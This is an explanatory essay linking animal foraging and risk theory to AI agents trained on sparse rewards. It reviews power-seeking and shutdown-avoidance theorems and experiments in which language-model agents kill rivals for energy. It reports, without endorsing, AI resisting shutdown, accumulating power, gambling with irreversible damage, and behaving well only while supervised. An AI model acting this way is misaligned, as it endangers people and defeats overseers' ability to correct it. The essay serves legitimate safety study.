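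The steady flowers had also been the better ones during evolution, which might have explained why the bees preferred them. So Niv and colleagues evolved new bees with two colors of steady flowers, one holding 0.8 microliters of nectar and the other 0.3. These bees also avoided variable flowers, although neither they nor their ancestors had encountered one before.

The evolved bees avoided the variable flowers because they learned fast, giving the latest flower a weight of about 80 percent. A bee that expected 1 microliter from a variable flower and found it empty would lower its estimate to 0.2 and return to the steady color, where it could learn nothing more about the variable one. Niv and colleagues prove that a simple learner of this kind visits the variable flowers less than half the time at any learning rate, and less often the faster it learns. In a laboratory test they cite, real bumblebees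 made about 85 percent of their visits to steady flowers when both types gave the same average amount of nectar.

The bees' preference resembles the cautious half of the energy-budget rule, but they had no threshold to reach and could not starve. In *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, Buchkremer and Reinhold (2010) similarly found that foragers using simple rules that come close to maximizing long-term intake preferred steady amounts and variable delays, as many real animals do.

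An agent trained on rare rewards may give up on a gamble before learning that it is worth taking, as people do with a slot machine that rarely pays out. Best-of-k training can't strengthen a method until that method succeeds at least once. Collecting more attempts, or making the agent keep trying methods that have failed, weakens this tendency to give up early, known as the hot stove effect.

The same reliance on small samples can make a learner give too little weight to rare disasters. If an action causes a disaster once in 1,000 uses, about 90 percent of learners will see none in their first 100 uses. Those learners may avoid a harmless option whose payoff varies and keep choosing one that seems steady but is occasionally catastrophic.

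### Death and the reset

Danger also harms an animal more than it harms most agents in training. Suppose a bird has a 0.5 percent chance of dying each day, so it can expect to live about 200 days. Feeding in the open would give it 10 percent more food a day but raise its daily risk of death to 1.5 percent. It could then expect to live only about 67 days and to eat almost two-thirds less food in total.

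Suppose an agent in training can take a shortcut that raises its reward by 10 percent but destroys the agent in 1 percent of episodes. After each episode, the designers reset the environment and the agent starts again intact. The shortcut raises the agent's average reward by about 9 percent, so training favors it. A destroyed agent loses only the reward it would have earned in the rest of that episode, and it loses nothing if it had already collected its reward.

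Rewarding an agent only for reaching a threshold can make its gambling more dangerous. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) studies a process that succeeds if it reaches a target before it enters a fatal region. Under that objective, dying and failing safely both score 0. An agent that is about to fail anyway loses nothing by risking death, so its preference for high-variance actions can extend to deadly ones.

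Rewarding an agent for the best of several attempts has the same weakness. If one attempt succeeds and another deletes a user's files, the best result is still a success, so the deletion doesn't lower the reward. Ignoring failed attempts makes sense for math problems, but not for actions that affect anything outside the test.

Ordinary rewards can encourage caution when failure would cut off many future rewards. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyzes agents that need a budget to keep operating. An agent with a large enough budget takes the action with the highest average reward, and the budget it needs to do this shrinks as the task nears its end. Under some conditions, an agent with a small budget instead takes the action most likely to keep it running, regardless of reward. This is a theoretical result about ideal agents, so it doesn't show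 that training produces such caution.

Removing resets alone doesn't seem to make agents cautious. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests continuously trained robot-control agents in eight simulated tasks where researchers can adjust how common and severe the irreversible states are. As these states become more common, the agents' performance collapses because they get permanently stuck. A safety mechanism meant to recover them works only in some cases.

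An agent with only one life can't learn from its own death. Animals can still evolve caution because careful ones are more likely to survive and reproduce. Resets let a single agent learn from fatal mistakes, but they also mean it loses little by making them. Designers can keep the resets and penalize irreversible damage, which discourages dangerous behavior without ending the agent's training.

A penalty for irreversible damage would have to be large to discourage gambling. Suppose an agent that will otherwise fail safely can try something with a 30 percent chance of earning a reward of 1 and a 5 percent chance of irreversible damage. Trying it still gives the agent a higher expected reward unless the penalty is more than six times the reward. If the damage is too rare to happen in training, the agent will never receive the penalty, however large it is.

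## Stores, danger and territory: when animals accumulate resources

An animal that expects hard times can store food beforehand instead of waiting and then gambling. The marginal value theorem can't explain storage, because it only predicts when a forager should leave a food source and assumes that a seed is worth the same to a starving bird as to a full one.

Biologists including Alasdair Houston and John McNamara developed state-dependent models, in which the value of food depends on the animal's reserves. These models predict that an animal with an unreliable food supply will store more, but will stop at some point because storing has drawbacks. Whether an AI agent would stop depends largely on whether it faces similar drawbacks.

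### The best amount of fat

Fat keeps a bird alive when it can't feed, but it also makes the bird slower to escape from predators. Suppose a storm that prevents feeding starts every 20 days on average, and each day of a storm has an even chance of being the last. A bird with enough fat for R days starves if a storm lasts longer than that, which has a probability of 0.5^R. Suppose also that each day's worth of fat adds 5 in 10,000 to the daily chance that a predator catches the bird. If the bird refills its reserves between storms, the expected number of deaths per 10,000 days is

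500 × 0.5^R + 5R

| Days of fat | Deaths from starvation | Deaths from extra weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 | 10 | 135 |
| 4 | 31 | 20 | 51 |
| 6 | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| 8 | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| 10 | less than 1 | 50 | 50 |

The bird does best with six days of fat. If it has two days' worth, adding a third prevents about 62 deaths from starvation and causes 5 from predation, so it should eat. If it has eight days' worth, adding a ninth prevents about 1 death from starvation and causes 5 from predation, so it should not eat the same food.

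Having reserves four days below the best level is much worse for a bird than having them four days above it. A more detailed model in *Fatness and fitness* has the same asymmetry, because the risk of starvation rises very fast as reserves shrink, while the risk of predation rises slowly as they grow. A bird that is unsure of the best level should therefore err toward carrying more.

How long storms last matters more than how often they start. If storms started twice as often, the best store would rise only from six days to seven. If each stormy day had a 70 percent chance of leading to another, the best store would rise to ten days.

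Gathering food can be dangerous too. In the model in *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality*, animals risk predation only while foraging. They also risk illness from obesity, and that risk rises increasingly steeply with weight.

Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016), in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans*, calculated how much an animal should eat at each level of reserves. Their animal finds food in each period with probability p, can eat up to 10 units, and uses 1. It is safe from starvation with 2 units in reserve, has an even chance of starving with 1, and always starves with none. Each extra unit of weight raises its chance of dying from other causes by 1 percent. They solved the problem backward:

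1. For the last period, they found the amount of food that gives the best chance of survival at each level of reserves.
2. For the period before, they found the best amount again, assuming that the animal would then follow the rule from step 1.
3. They repeated this for 100 periods, which gave a rule for an animal with a long future.

An animal that always finds food should eat only when its reserves fall to 2 units. This threshold rises to 4 units if the animal finds food 80 percent of the time, and to 7 if it finds food 40 percent of the time. When extra weight is more dangerous, the animal should store less, and the best amount to store depends less on how reliable the food is.

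### Birds with unreliable food

Ekman and Hake tested this prediction on captive greenfinches in 1990. The birds either had food available all the time or received the same total amount at unpredictable times of day. Nettle and colleagues report that ten of the eleven birds gained weight on the unpredictable schedule, and the lightest birds responded most. In flocks of willow tits, low-ranking birds carried the most fat, presumably because others could push them away from food. The low-ranking birds lost weight when researchers removed the dominant ones.

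Birds can store more energy without eating more. Bateson and Pepper (2023), in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, describe a 19-week experiment in which researchers removed starlings' food for a random five-hour period on five days a week. These starlings became about 2.7 percent heavier than birds with constant access to food, although they ate slightly less. They also regrew fewer feathers, and their telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shortened faster. They may therefore have built up fat by spending less energy maintaining their bodies.

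Unpredictable food doesn't always make birds gain weight. Starlings gained weight when researchers unpredictably cut their feeding time by 29 percent, but lost weight when the cut was 40 percent. Zebra finches don't show the effect. *How foraging works* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2019) reports that crows and magpies lost weight when food was unpredictable, and suggests that larger birds in mild climates can wait out a shortage.

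Most of these experiments made feeding both irregular and unpredictable. To separate the two, Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025) took food away from 16 starlings for five hours on half of the days in a 32-day experiment (*Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*). Eight birds got a reliable warning, a green food compartment, an hour beforehand. The other eight saw the green compartment equally often, but at times unrelated to when food would disappear.

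The birds without a useful warning were heavier overall, as the storage models predict. But both groups gained weight, about 1.9 percent on average, with no sign that either gained faster. The warned birds unexpectedly ate less during the warning, yet lost less weight while the food was gone, probably because they used less energy. With only eight birds in each group, the experiment is weak evidence that unpredictability adds much to the effect of irregular meals.

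### Mixed evidence in people

Nettle and colleagues proposed that people also evolved to store more fat when their access to food is uncertain, and that this helps explain obesity. To test this "insurance hypothesis," they combined 301 results from 125 studies. People who reported insecure access to food had 21 percent higher odds of a high body weight. A correction for unpublished negative results reduced the estimate by about a third but did not eliminate it.

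The association varied widely between groups. Among women in high-income countries, the odds were about 50 percent higher for those with insecure access to food. There was no clear association in men, little in children, and none on average in low- and middle-income countries.

Nettle and colleagues suggest that food in poorer countries often contains too little energy for people to build up the reserves they would otherwise carry. When they limited how much their simulated animals could eat at once, the reliability of food explained only 20 percent of the variation in reserves, down from 77 percent. In Trinidad and Tobago, people with insecure access to food were no heavier than others, but were more likely to say they were trying to gain weight.

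The difference between men and women is harder to explain. If extra weight was more harmful to men in the evolutionary past, the model predicts that men will respond less to food insecurity. It also predicts that men will be extremely lean, but their weight has risen worldwide as steeply as women's. Nettle and colleagues conclude that food insecurity can be only one of several causes of obesity.

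More recent findings are mixed. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity* reports a higher risk of obesity under severe food insecurity in an upper-middle-income country, with no difference between the sexes. *Food Insecurity and Adolescent Obesity in the United States* reports a link between obesity and moderate, but not severe, food insecurity.

Almost all of this evidence compares people in different circumstances, so something else, such as poverty, could cause both food insecurity and weight gain. Adjusting for income and similar factors barely changed the association, but Bateson and Pepper point out that no experiment has directly shown that food insecurity makes people gain weight. The hypothesis has much better support in starlings than in humans.

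### Searching harder when food is uncertain

Laboratory animals often respond more to a signal that food follows only some of the time than to one that food always follows. Anselme and Güntürkün argue that the mechanism behind this, which they call incentive hope, also makes wild animals search harder when food is uncertain. On their account, animals prefer a guaranteed reward, but when they can't avoid uncertainty, it increases their motivation to search, which lets them eat or hoard more.

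They used a simulation to test whether this could work. Eight foragers each took 3,000 steps through a safe environment, where 800 signals all led to food. Eight more searched an environment with 200 real signals and 200 false ones, and another eight searched one with 60 of each. The groups covered 19 percent of the safe environment, 68 percent of the moderately unpredictable one and 56 percent of the poorest. Their fat stayed about level in the first, rose in the second and fell in the third.

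Anselme and Güntürkün programmed the foragers to be more motivated in unpredictable environments, so the simulation can't show that uncertainty makes animals more motivated. It shows only that extra motivation can more than make up for a moderate shortage of food. The foragers in the poorest environment were the most motivated and still lost fat.

Several commentators objected to the theory. One commentary, also titled *How Foraging Works* (2019), argued that the body's control of energy balance already makes animals forage harder when they run short, so unpredictability may be just one more input to that system. *Random isn't real* (Symes and Wheatley, 2019) objected that food in nature is clumped, so finding one item makes another more likely. Anselme and Güntürkün replied that an animal still has to search within a clump. They accepted Houston and Malhotra's criticism that the model doesn't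 suit laboratory experiments on risk-sensitive foraging, partly because it leaves out choices between different amounts of food.

Experiments on starlings support the first half of the theory better than the second. *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption* reports that the birds worked harder for food when it became less reliable, but ate less overall. They still gained weight, so the extra fat can't have come from eating more.

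### When to stop gathering

In 1988, the ecologist Joel Brown extended the marginal value theorem to include danger. Under his rule, a forager should leave a patch when its harvest rate H falls to

H = C + P + M

An animal should leave a patch when the rate at which it finds food falls to C + P + M, where C is the energy it spends on foraging, P is the danger from predators, and M is the value of what it could be doing instead, all measured in food per minute. Suppose a mouse digging for seeds uses energy worth 2 seeds a minute, faces danger from owls equivalent to 5, and gives up other opportunities worth 3. It should leave when it is finding 10 seeds a minute. If moonlight helps the owls and raises the danger to 9, the mouse should leave at 14, with more seeds still in the ground. Ecologists use the food that animals leave behind to measure how dangerous the animals find a place.

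In the model in *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain*, an animal can court mates when it isn't foraging, so it may have reason to stop feeding even when feeding is perfectly safe.

To express danger in seeds, Brown's rule uses

P = μF / F′

where μ is the chance of being killed per minute, F is the value of the animal's future if it survives, and F′ is how much one more seed would add to that value. If μ is 0.001, F is 100 and F′ is 0.02, the danger costs 5 seeds a minute. Now suppose the mouse has eaten well, so that its future is worth 120 and another seed would add only 0.01. The owls are no more likely to catch it, but the danger now costs 12 seeds a minute.

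In 1994, Colin Clark called this pattern the asset-protection principle, under which an animal with more to lose should take fewer risks with its life. Reserves therefore make an animal more cautious both by improving its prospects and by reducing its need for more food.

Wild animals seem to accept danger to get food. In *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees*, birds that resumed feeding sooner after a sign of a predator also foraged more in general. Neither habit predicted whether a bird survived the year, so the study doesn't show which balance of food and danger was best.

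### When a territory pays

An animal can also secure food by keeping others away from it. In 1964, the ecologist Jerram Brown proposed that animals should defend a territory only when they gain more from it than they lose by defending it. Biologists call this condition economic defendability.

Gill and Wolf tested this in 1975 on golden-winged sunbirds in Kenya, which defend patches of flowers and feed on the nectar. They estimated that a bird uses about 400 calories an hour resting, 1,000 foraging and 3,000 chasing off intruders. (A food label's calorie is 1,000 of these.) A bird has to forage for about 4 hours a day when each flower holds 2 microliters of nectar, but only 2.7 hours when each holds 3.

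If defending the flowers raises the nectar from 2 to 3 microliters, the bird can rest for an extra 1.3 hours, which saves 780 calories. Defense takes about 0.28 hours a day and uses 728 calories more than resting for that time, so the net gain is only 52 calories. If defense raised the nectar to just 2.8 microliters, the bird would lose energy. The result fits the theory, but the margin is so narrow that small errors in the estimates could reverse it.

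By the same figures, defense may not be worthwhile when food is abundant. If undefended flowers held 4 microliters and defense raised this to 6, the bird would save only about 0.7 hours of foraging, or 400 calories, which is less than the energy it would spend on defense. When flowers are very sparse, a bird needs a larger area with a longer border to patrol, so defense takes more energy. Territories should therefore be most common where food is moderately abundant.

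The number of rivals also affects whether a bird benefits from defending its flowers. A bird with no competitors gains nothing from defense, however valuable the flowers are, and one with too many would spend all day chasing rivals away.

### What would have to be true of an artificial agent

These models are about animals, so applying them to AI is an inference. A bird lives on the food it looks for, whereas a reward in training is only a score. An agent that goes 10,000 steps without a reward doesn't starve, so rare rewards alone don't give it the bird's reason to store anything. It would have that reason only if it used something in unreliable supply, such as computing time or money, although it might also gather resources to keep its options open.

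The resources must also last until they are useful. If the designers reset everything after each episode, the agent can save only for needs that arise within that episode. Even if its money or files survive the reset, the agent gets no credit for saving them for a later episode unless training rewards results across episodes.

Accumulating resources helps an agent only if it can also convert them into reward. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests gains nothing from a bank balance unless it can spend the money on something that helps it pass.

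Finally, holding resources must place little burden on the agent. Money and computing credits don't slow an agent down as fat slows a bird, so they avoid much of the danger that limits fat. But a light burden doesn't by itself make unlimited storage worthwhile. If fat were a tenth as dangerous to carry, the bird in the storm example should carry nine days' worth instead of six. Each extra day of fat protects it only against longer and rarer storms, so even a small danger eventually outweighs the benefit.

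The upper limit on accumulation disappears if gathering and holding resources has no downside, or if each extra unit keeps adding more reward than the agent gives up to get and keep it. An agent that earns a point for every task it completes might always benefit from more computing power, but the benefit is capped for an agent that gets a single reward of 1 for finishing one task. If that agent already succeeds 95 percent of the time, more computing power can add at most 0.05 to its expected reward, whereas if it succeeds only 1 percent of the time, extra resources could add up to 0.99, provided they help with the task. Hard tasks with rare rewards can therefore make resources more valuable.

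Gathering resources also takes time the agent could spend on its task, and designers can discourage it further by penalizing agents that take more than they need. If the agent would lose its store when shut down, the asset-protection principle suggests that a larger store would give it more reason to avoid shutdown, but also more reason to avoid risky actions that might get it shut down.

Keeping resources from others is worthwhile only under the further condition that the others would otherwise use them up. An agent with its own fixed allowance of computing time gains nothing by blocking other agents. If several agents share a limited supply, an agent could benefit from blocking the others, as the sunbirds do, when the extra computing time is worth more than the effort of securing it.

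## From resources to power: what the theorems show

The usual argument that AI systems would seek power starts from the observation that money, computing capacity and staying switched on help with almost any goal. The argument doesn't depend on what the systems consume, whereas a sunbird guards flowers because it drinks nectar. Stephen Omohundro made this point about AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Researchers call the idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means, or instruments. Bostrom's list of these means includes survival, resources, better technology, better reasoning and keeping one's current goals.

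Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's definition combines the claim that these things would help with many goals and the claim that many agents would therefore pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, explains why usefulness doesn't guarantee pursuit. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to earn it, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, the mouse leaves seeds in the ground when owls are about because the food isn't worth the risk.

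### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R is a function that assigns a reward to each state, and V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s if it followed the best policy for R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total to an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

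Suppose a robot faces two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a single room, where it must stay. The other leads to a hallway with three rooms, where it must pick one and stay. If each room's reward per step is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 0.5 in the single room, the average of one random number, and 0.75 in the hallway, the average of the highest of three.

If one of the four rooms, chosen at random, holds a reward of 1 and there is no reward anywhere else, the hallway is the right choice three times in four. This is a sparse reward, and discounting doesn't affect the result because only one door leads to any reward.

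Discounting does matter if every state, including the hallway, has a random reward between 0 and 1. The hallway is then the better choice with probability 1/2 + γ/4, where γ is the discount factor. A robot that counts only the reward from its next step (γ = 0) is equally likely to prefer either door, while one with γ = 0.99 has almost a 75 percent chance of preferring the hallway.

### Proof by swapping rewards

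The proof swaps rewards between states. If a reward function makes the single room the best choice, ignoring any reward in the hallway itself, then swapping that room's reward with the reward of any one of the other three rooms makes the hallway the best choice. Each swap therefore gives every reward function that favors the single room its own counterpart that favors the hallway, so the single room is the best choice in at most half of the possible arrangements. Because there are three rooms to swap with, it is the best choice in only a quarter of them.

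Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the ways of rearranging a reward function. Their result holds for any starting function, including one that rewards only one state.

They apply the same reasoning to shutdown, which they represent as a state the agent can never leave. If an agent maximizes its long-run average reward, most reward functions favor ending up in some other state. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Under most reward functions over those outcomes, the player should avoid being caught immediately, even though most of these functions are very different from the game's real score.

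However, the choice that gives an agent more power isn't always optimal. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one route keeps three end states within reach and another keeps only two of those three. The first route has more power (0.75 against 0.67), but it is a detour unless the best end state is the one the second route can't reach, so it is optimal only a third of the time.

Resources also don't appear in the theorems. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents.

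### Options are useful only with information

In the hallway result, the three-in-four chance describes the uncertainty of an observer who doesn't know which room holds the robot's reward. An optimal robot has that information and walks straight to the room, so it faces no variance and has nothing to explore.

A robot that doesn't know where the reward is may gain nothing from the hallway. If it must pick a room blindly, it has a 25 percent chance of finding the reward through either door. If a sign behind each door shows where the reward is, its chance rises to 75 percent through the hallway but stays at 25 percent through the door to the single room. Keeping options open helps an uncertain agent only if it will learn which option to use. For the same reason, trying a new bush helps a bird only if the result can change its later choices.

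Turner and colleagues recognize that their formal definition of power can count outcomes an agent is very unlikely to reach. A policy exists under which any given person picks the winning lottery numbers, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. In their example, a left turn leads to two end states that are both easy to reach. A right turn leads to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The formal definition gives the right turn more power, although an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those two actions. For such an agent, they propose measuring power by the best policy it knows about, which gives the left turn more power. On that measure, an untrained agent in the 20-choice task has very little power over its reward, however many sequences it could in principle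 play.

### Food runs into limits, but options may not

Foraging models, in which food is close to the quantity being maximized, specify when an animal should leave a patch or stop storing fat. The power theorems compare two choices and show which is optimal for more reward functions, but they don't determine how many options an agent should gather before it stops.

Adding a cost can restore a limit, depending on the rewards. Suppose an agent can unlock up to 100 rooms at a cost of 0.009 each. It must decide how many to unlock before seeing what any of them contains, and can then collect the reward from one. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of n rooms is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The tenth room adds 0.0091 to this average and the eleventh adds 0.0076, so the agent should stop at ten.

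If one of 100 rooms holds a reward of 1 and the others are empty, each room the agent unlocks adds 0.01 to its expected reward, however many it has already unlocked. It should therefore unlock all 100. A single rare reward removes the diminishing returns that make a forager stop. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect sparse rewards to encourage accumulation, but it holds only until the agent learns where the reward is, because it then needs only that room.

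Gallow makes a similar point with an agent whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this agent, because it would delay the milk.

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. An agent divides its resources among regions of the universe and wants to improve the state of the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region, can extract more resources from it than it spends there, and can use the surplus to do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan exploits that region. An agent that cares about the region by at most c will still exploit it when the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

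This resembles Brown's rule for when a forager should stop, with damage to the region as one more cost. Thorstad objects that designers can choose how much the agent cares about each region. If they give high weight to the region where people live, the same model predicts that the agent will move resources into it. This is a fair criticism of the model as a prediction about all AI systems. But a reward given only for finishing a task gives no weight to anything else, so an agent that faithfully maximized it would fit the model's assumption of indifference unless the designers added other rewards or penalties.

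### From random rewards to trained agents

Thorstad argues that the theorems are a poor guide to what trained agents will do, because designers don't choose reward functions at random. An agent pursues its own goals, not a rearranged version of them. Suppose a decent person can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favor one of the crimes, but adding more crimes to the list doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

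Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to close the gap by considering only the goals compatible with an agent's training, meaning those for which its behavior in training was optimal.

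They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behavior equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a trained agent in a situation unlike any it met in training, where it can either shut down or continue. The proof has three steps:

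1. Training never tested how much the agent values the states it can reach from here. Rearranging those values therefore produces another goal that is equally compatible with its training.
2. The agent can collect the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. A goal can therefore favor shutdown only if it values shutdown more than any of those states.
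3. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of any such state produces a goal that favors continuing.

With n such states, about n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, or about 75 percent for three states and 99 percent for 99 states.

A state counts toward n only if the agent is patient enough for repeated visits to be worth more than one immediate reward. A state the agent can stay in, and that takes d steps longer to reach than shutdown, counts if γ^d/(1 − γ) is greater than 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, such a state can be up to 21 steps farther away than shutdown, and with 0.99, up to 458. Agents trained on distant rewards need high discount factors, so this part of the argument applies well to them.

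The other assumptions are harder to accept. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with the training rewards, and that rewards are never negative. They also assume a finite number of states and actions, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They list these assumptions and call for work on relaxing them.

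The most doubtful assumption is that the goal is chosen at random, and the paper's CoinRun example counts against it. The agent learned the wrong goal, but that goal was closely tied to what it had seen in training rather than an arbitrary set of preferences about unfamiliar states. The argument may also fail for sparse goals. If the learned goal assigns zero value to every state in the new situation, swapping those values changes nothing, and the agent has no reason to prefer continuing to shutting down.

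Thorstad also shows that counting states can lead to strange conclusions. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If the single room in the robot example became a Dreamland with 30 states, a reward placed at random would be there 30 times in 33, so under the theorem the agent would usually go there. If real AI systems would behave this way, designers could easily make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that all 30 states are much the same, then the number of states beyond the shutdown button shouldn't matter much either.

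The second answer is more plausible, because an agent will usually value similar states similarly.

Two other works try to connect the theory to training. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends it from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers an argument that doesn't depend on counting. A policy with harmful goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior. It would therefore earn high rewards, and training would reinforce those goals. After training, it could seek power more openly. In this argument, training rather than chance selects the goals, but the policy must already have harmful, far-reaching goals for that selection to start.

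An agent that wants more power may not want enough of it to endanger humanity. Thorstad notes that money helps with many goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad also argues that language models understand such limits, and reports that GPT-4o rejected a suggestion to give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will act when a reward depends on the result.

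### How strong is the tendency?

Gallow tests instrumental convergence under an assumption that favors it, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. When such an agent makes a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings it more resources. Gallow finds only three general tendencies: to leave less to chance, to keep its current desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

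The tendency toward more choices works much like the hallway example. Suppose an agent can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others later, and each of the five is equally likely to be the one it values most. Waiting is then the better choice four times in five.

But the tendency to keep options open can lead an agent into danger. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more possible choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

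Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the claim. If one situation lets an agent do everything it could do in a second situation and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra power would improve the agent's prospects whatever its goals, almost any agent would choose it, and would accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to get it, even without a preference for variance.

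Real choices rarely fit these conditions, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25 percent and leaves the rest equally likely. The table shows the chance that each agent gets an outcome it wants.

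| What the agent wants | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| One particular outcome | 11% | 25% |
| Anything except one outcome | 100% | 92% |

An agent with a sparse goal resembles the one in the top row. It benefits most from the ability to make one particular thing happen, and much less from general protection against bad outcomes. The word "power" covers both, so knowing that the reward is sparse helps to predict which kind the agent would choose.

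The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most agents unless seeking it meant giving up a great deal or their prospects were already very good. If there were many powerful actors and none could hope for such control, the theory would predict much less.

An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. Each would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

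### What sparse-reward training supplies

Training on sparse rewards meets two of the conditions that make these arguments stronger. It requires long horizons, because the reward may be thousands of steps away. It also leaves intermediate behavior unspecified. If a coding agent is rewarded only when its program passes the tests, a passing attempt gets the same reward whether or not it uses borrowed computing power. Such training is compatible with more goals than training that scores each step.

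Sparse-reward training doesn't meet the theorems' condition that rewards are placed at random. Designers attach the reward to a particular task, and if that task never changes, the agent can learn one route and has no use for other options. Finishing the task often ends the episode too, in which case the most rewarding state is an end state and the agent loses nothing by stopping there. The theorems also describe optimal agents, and an agent that rarely finds the reward is not close to optimal.

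Training on many different tasks comes closer to the theorems' conditions. Suppose designers train the robot on thousands of tasks, put the reward in a random room each time, and reveal its location only after the robot has gone through a door. The robot would get an average reward of 0.75 per task by choosing the hallway and 0.25 by choosing the single room, so ordinary training would teach it to prefer the hallway. The robot does not have to pick goals at random, because the designers vary the tasks.

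What the robot learned would still depend on the details of its training. If it knew the reward's location from the start, it would learn to go directly to the right room. If the reward were in the single room nine times in ten and the robot had to choose a door before finding out where the reward was, it would learn to choose the single room and give up the hallway's extra options.

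## Resource acquisition and reward-seeking observed in trained models

Researchers have observed language models killing other agents for energy in a simulation and breaking promises because they believed their grader would reward it. But none of these experiments varied how sparse the training rewards were, so they can't show that sparse rewards caused the behavior. The best evidence is a single reinforcement-learning run in which reward-seeking increased during training.

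### Language models as foragers

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) came closest to a foraging experiment. It placed agents run by eight language models on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, gained 50 from each energy source it reached, and died when its energy ran out. It could also use 150 units to reproduce, give energy away, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no goal. The agents received no training reward in the simulation, so their behavior came from the prompt and what the models had learned earlier.

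When energy was plentiful, most GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced as soon as they had enough to do so, but a substantial minority accumulated much more first. Other agents stopped gathering when they had enough. GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped exploring once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. One agent with 343 units of energy stood still, although several energy sources were only two moves away.

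Masumori and Ikegami then tested extreme scarcity by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources, so killing the other agent could only delay death. In a separate test, they told an agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one version the path was safe, and in the other it crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly.

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, told it was in a game | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, poison |
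|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 percent of trials with the standard prompt. Judging by the percentages, each model seems to have had only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and one of six when told it was in a game. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

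The poison test is hard to interpret. Even the models that always obeyed got only about 7 squares north, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. A model that refused to enter may have done so because dying would have kept it from finishing the task.

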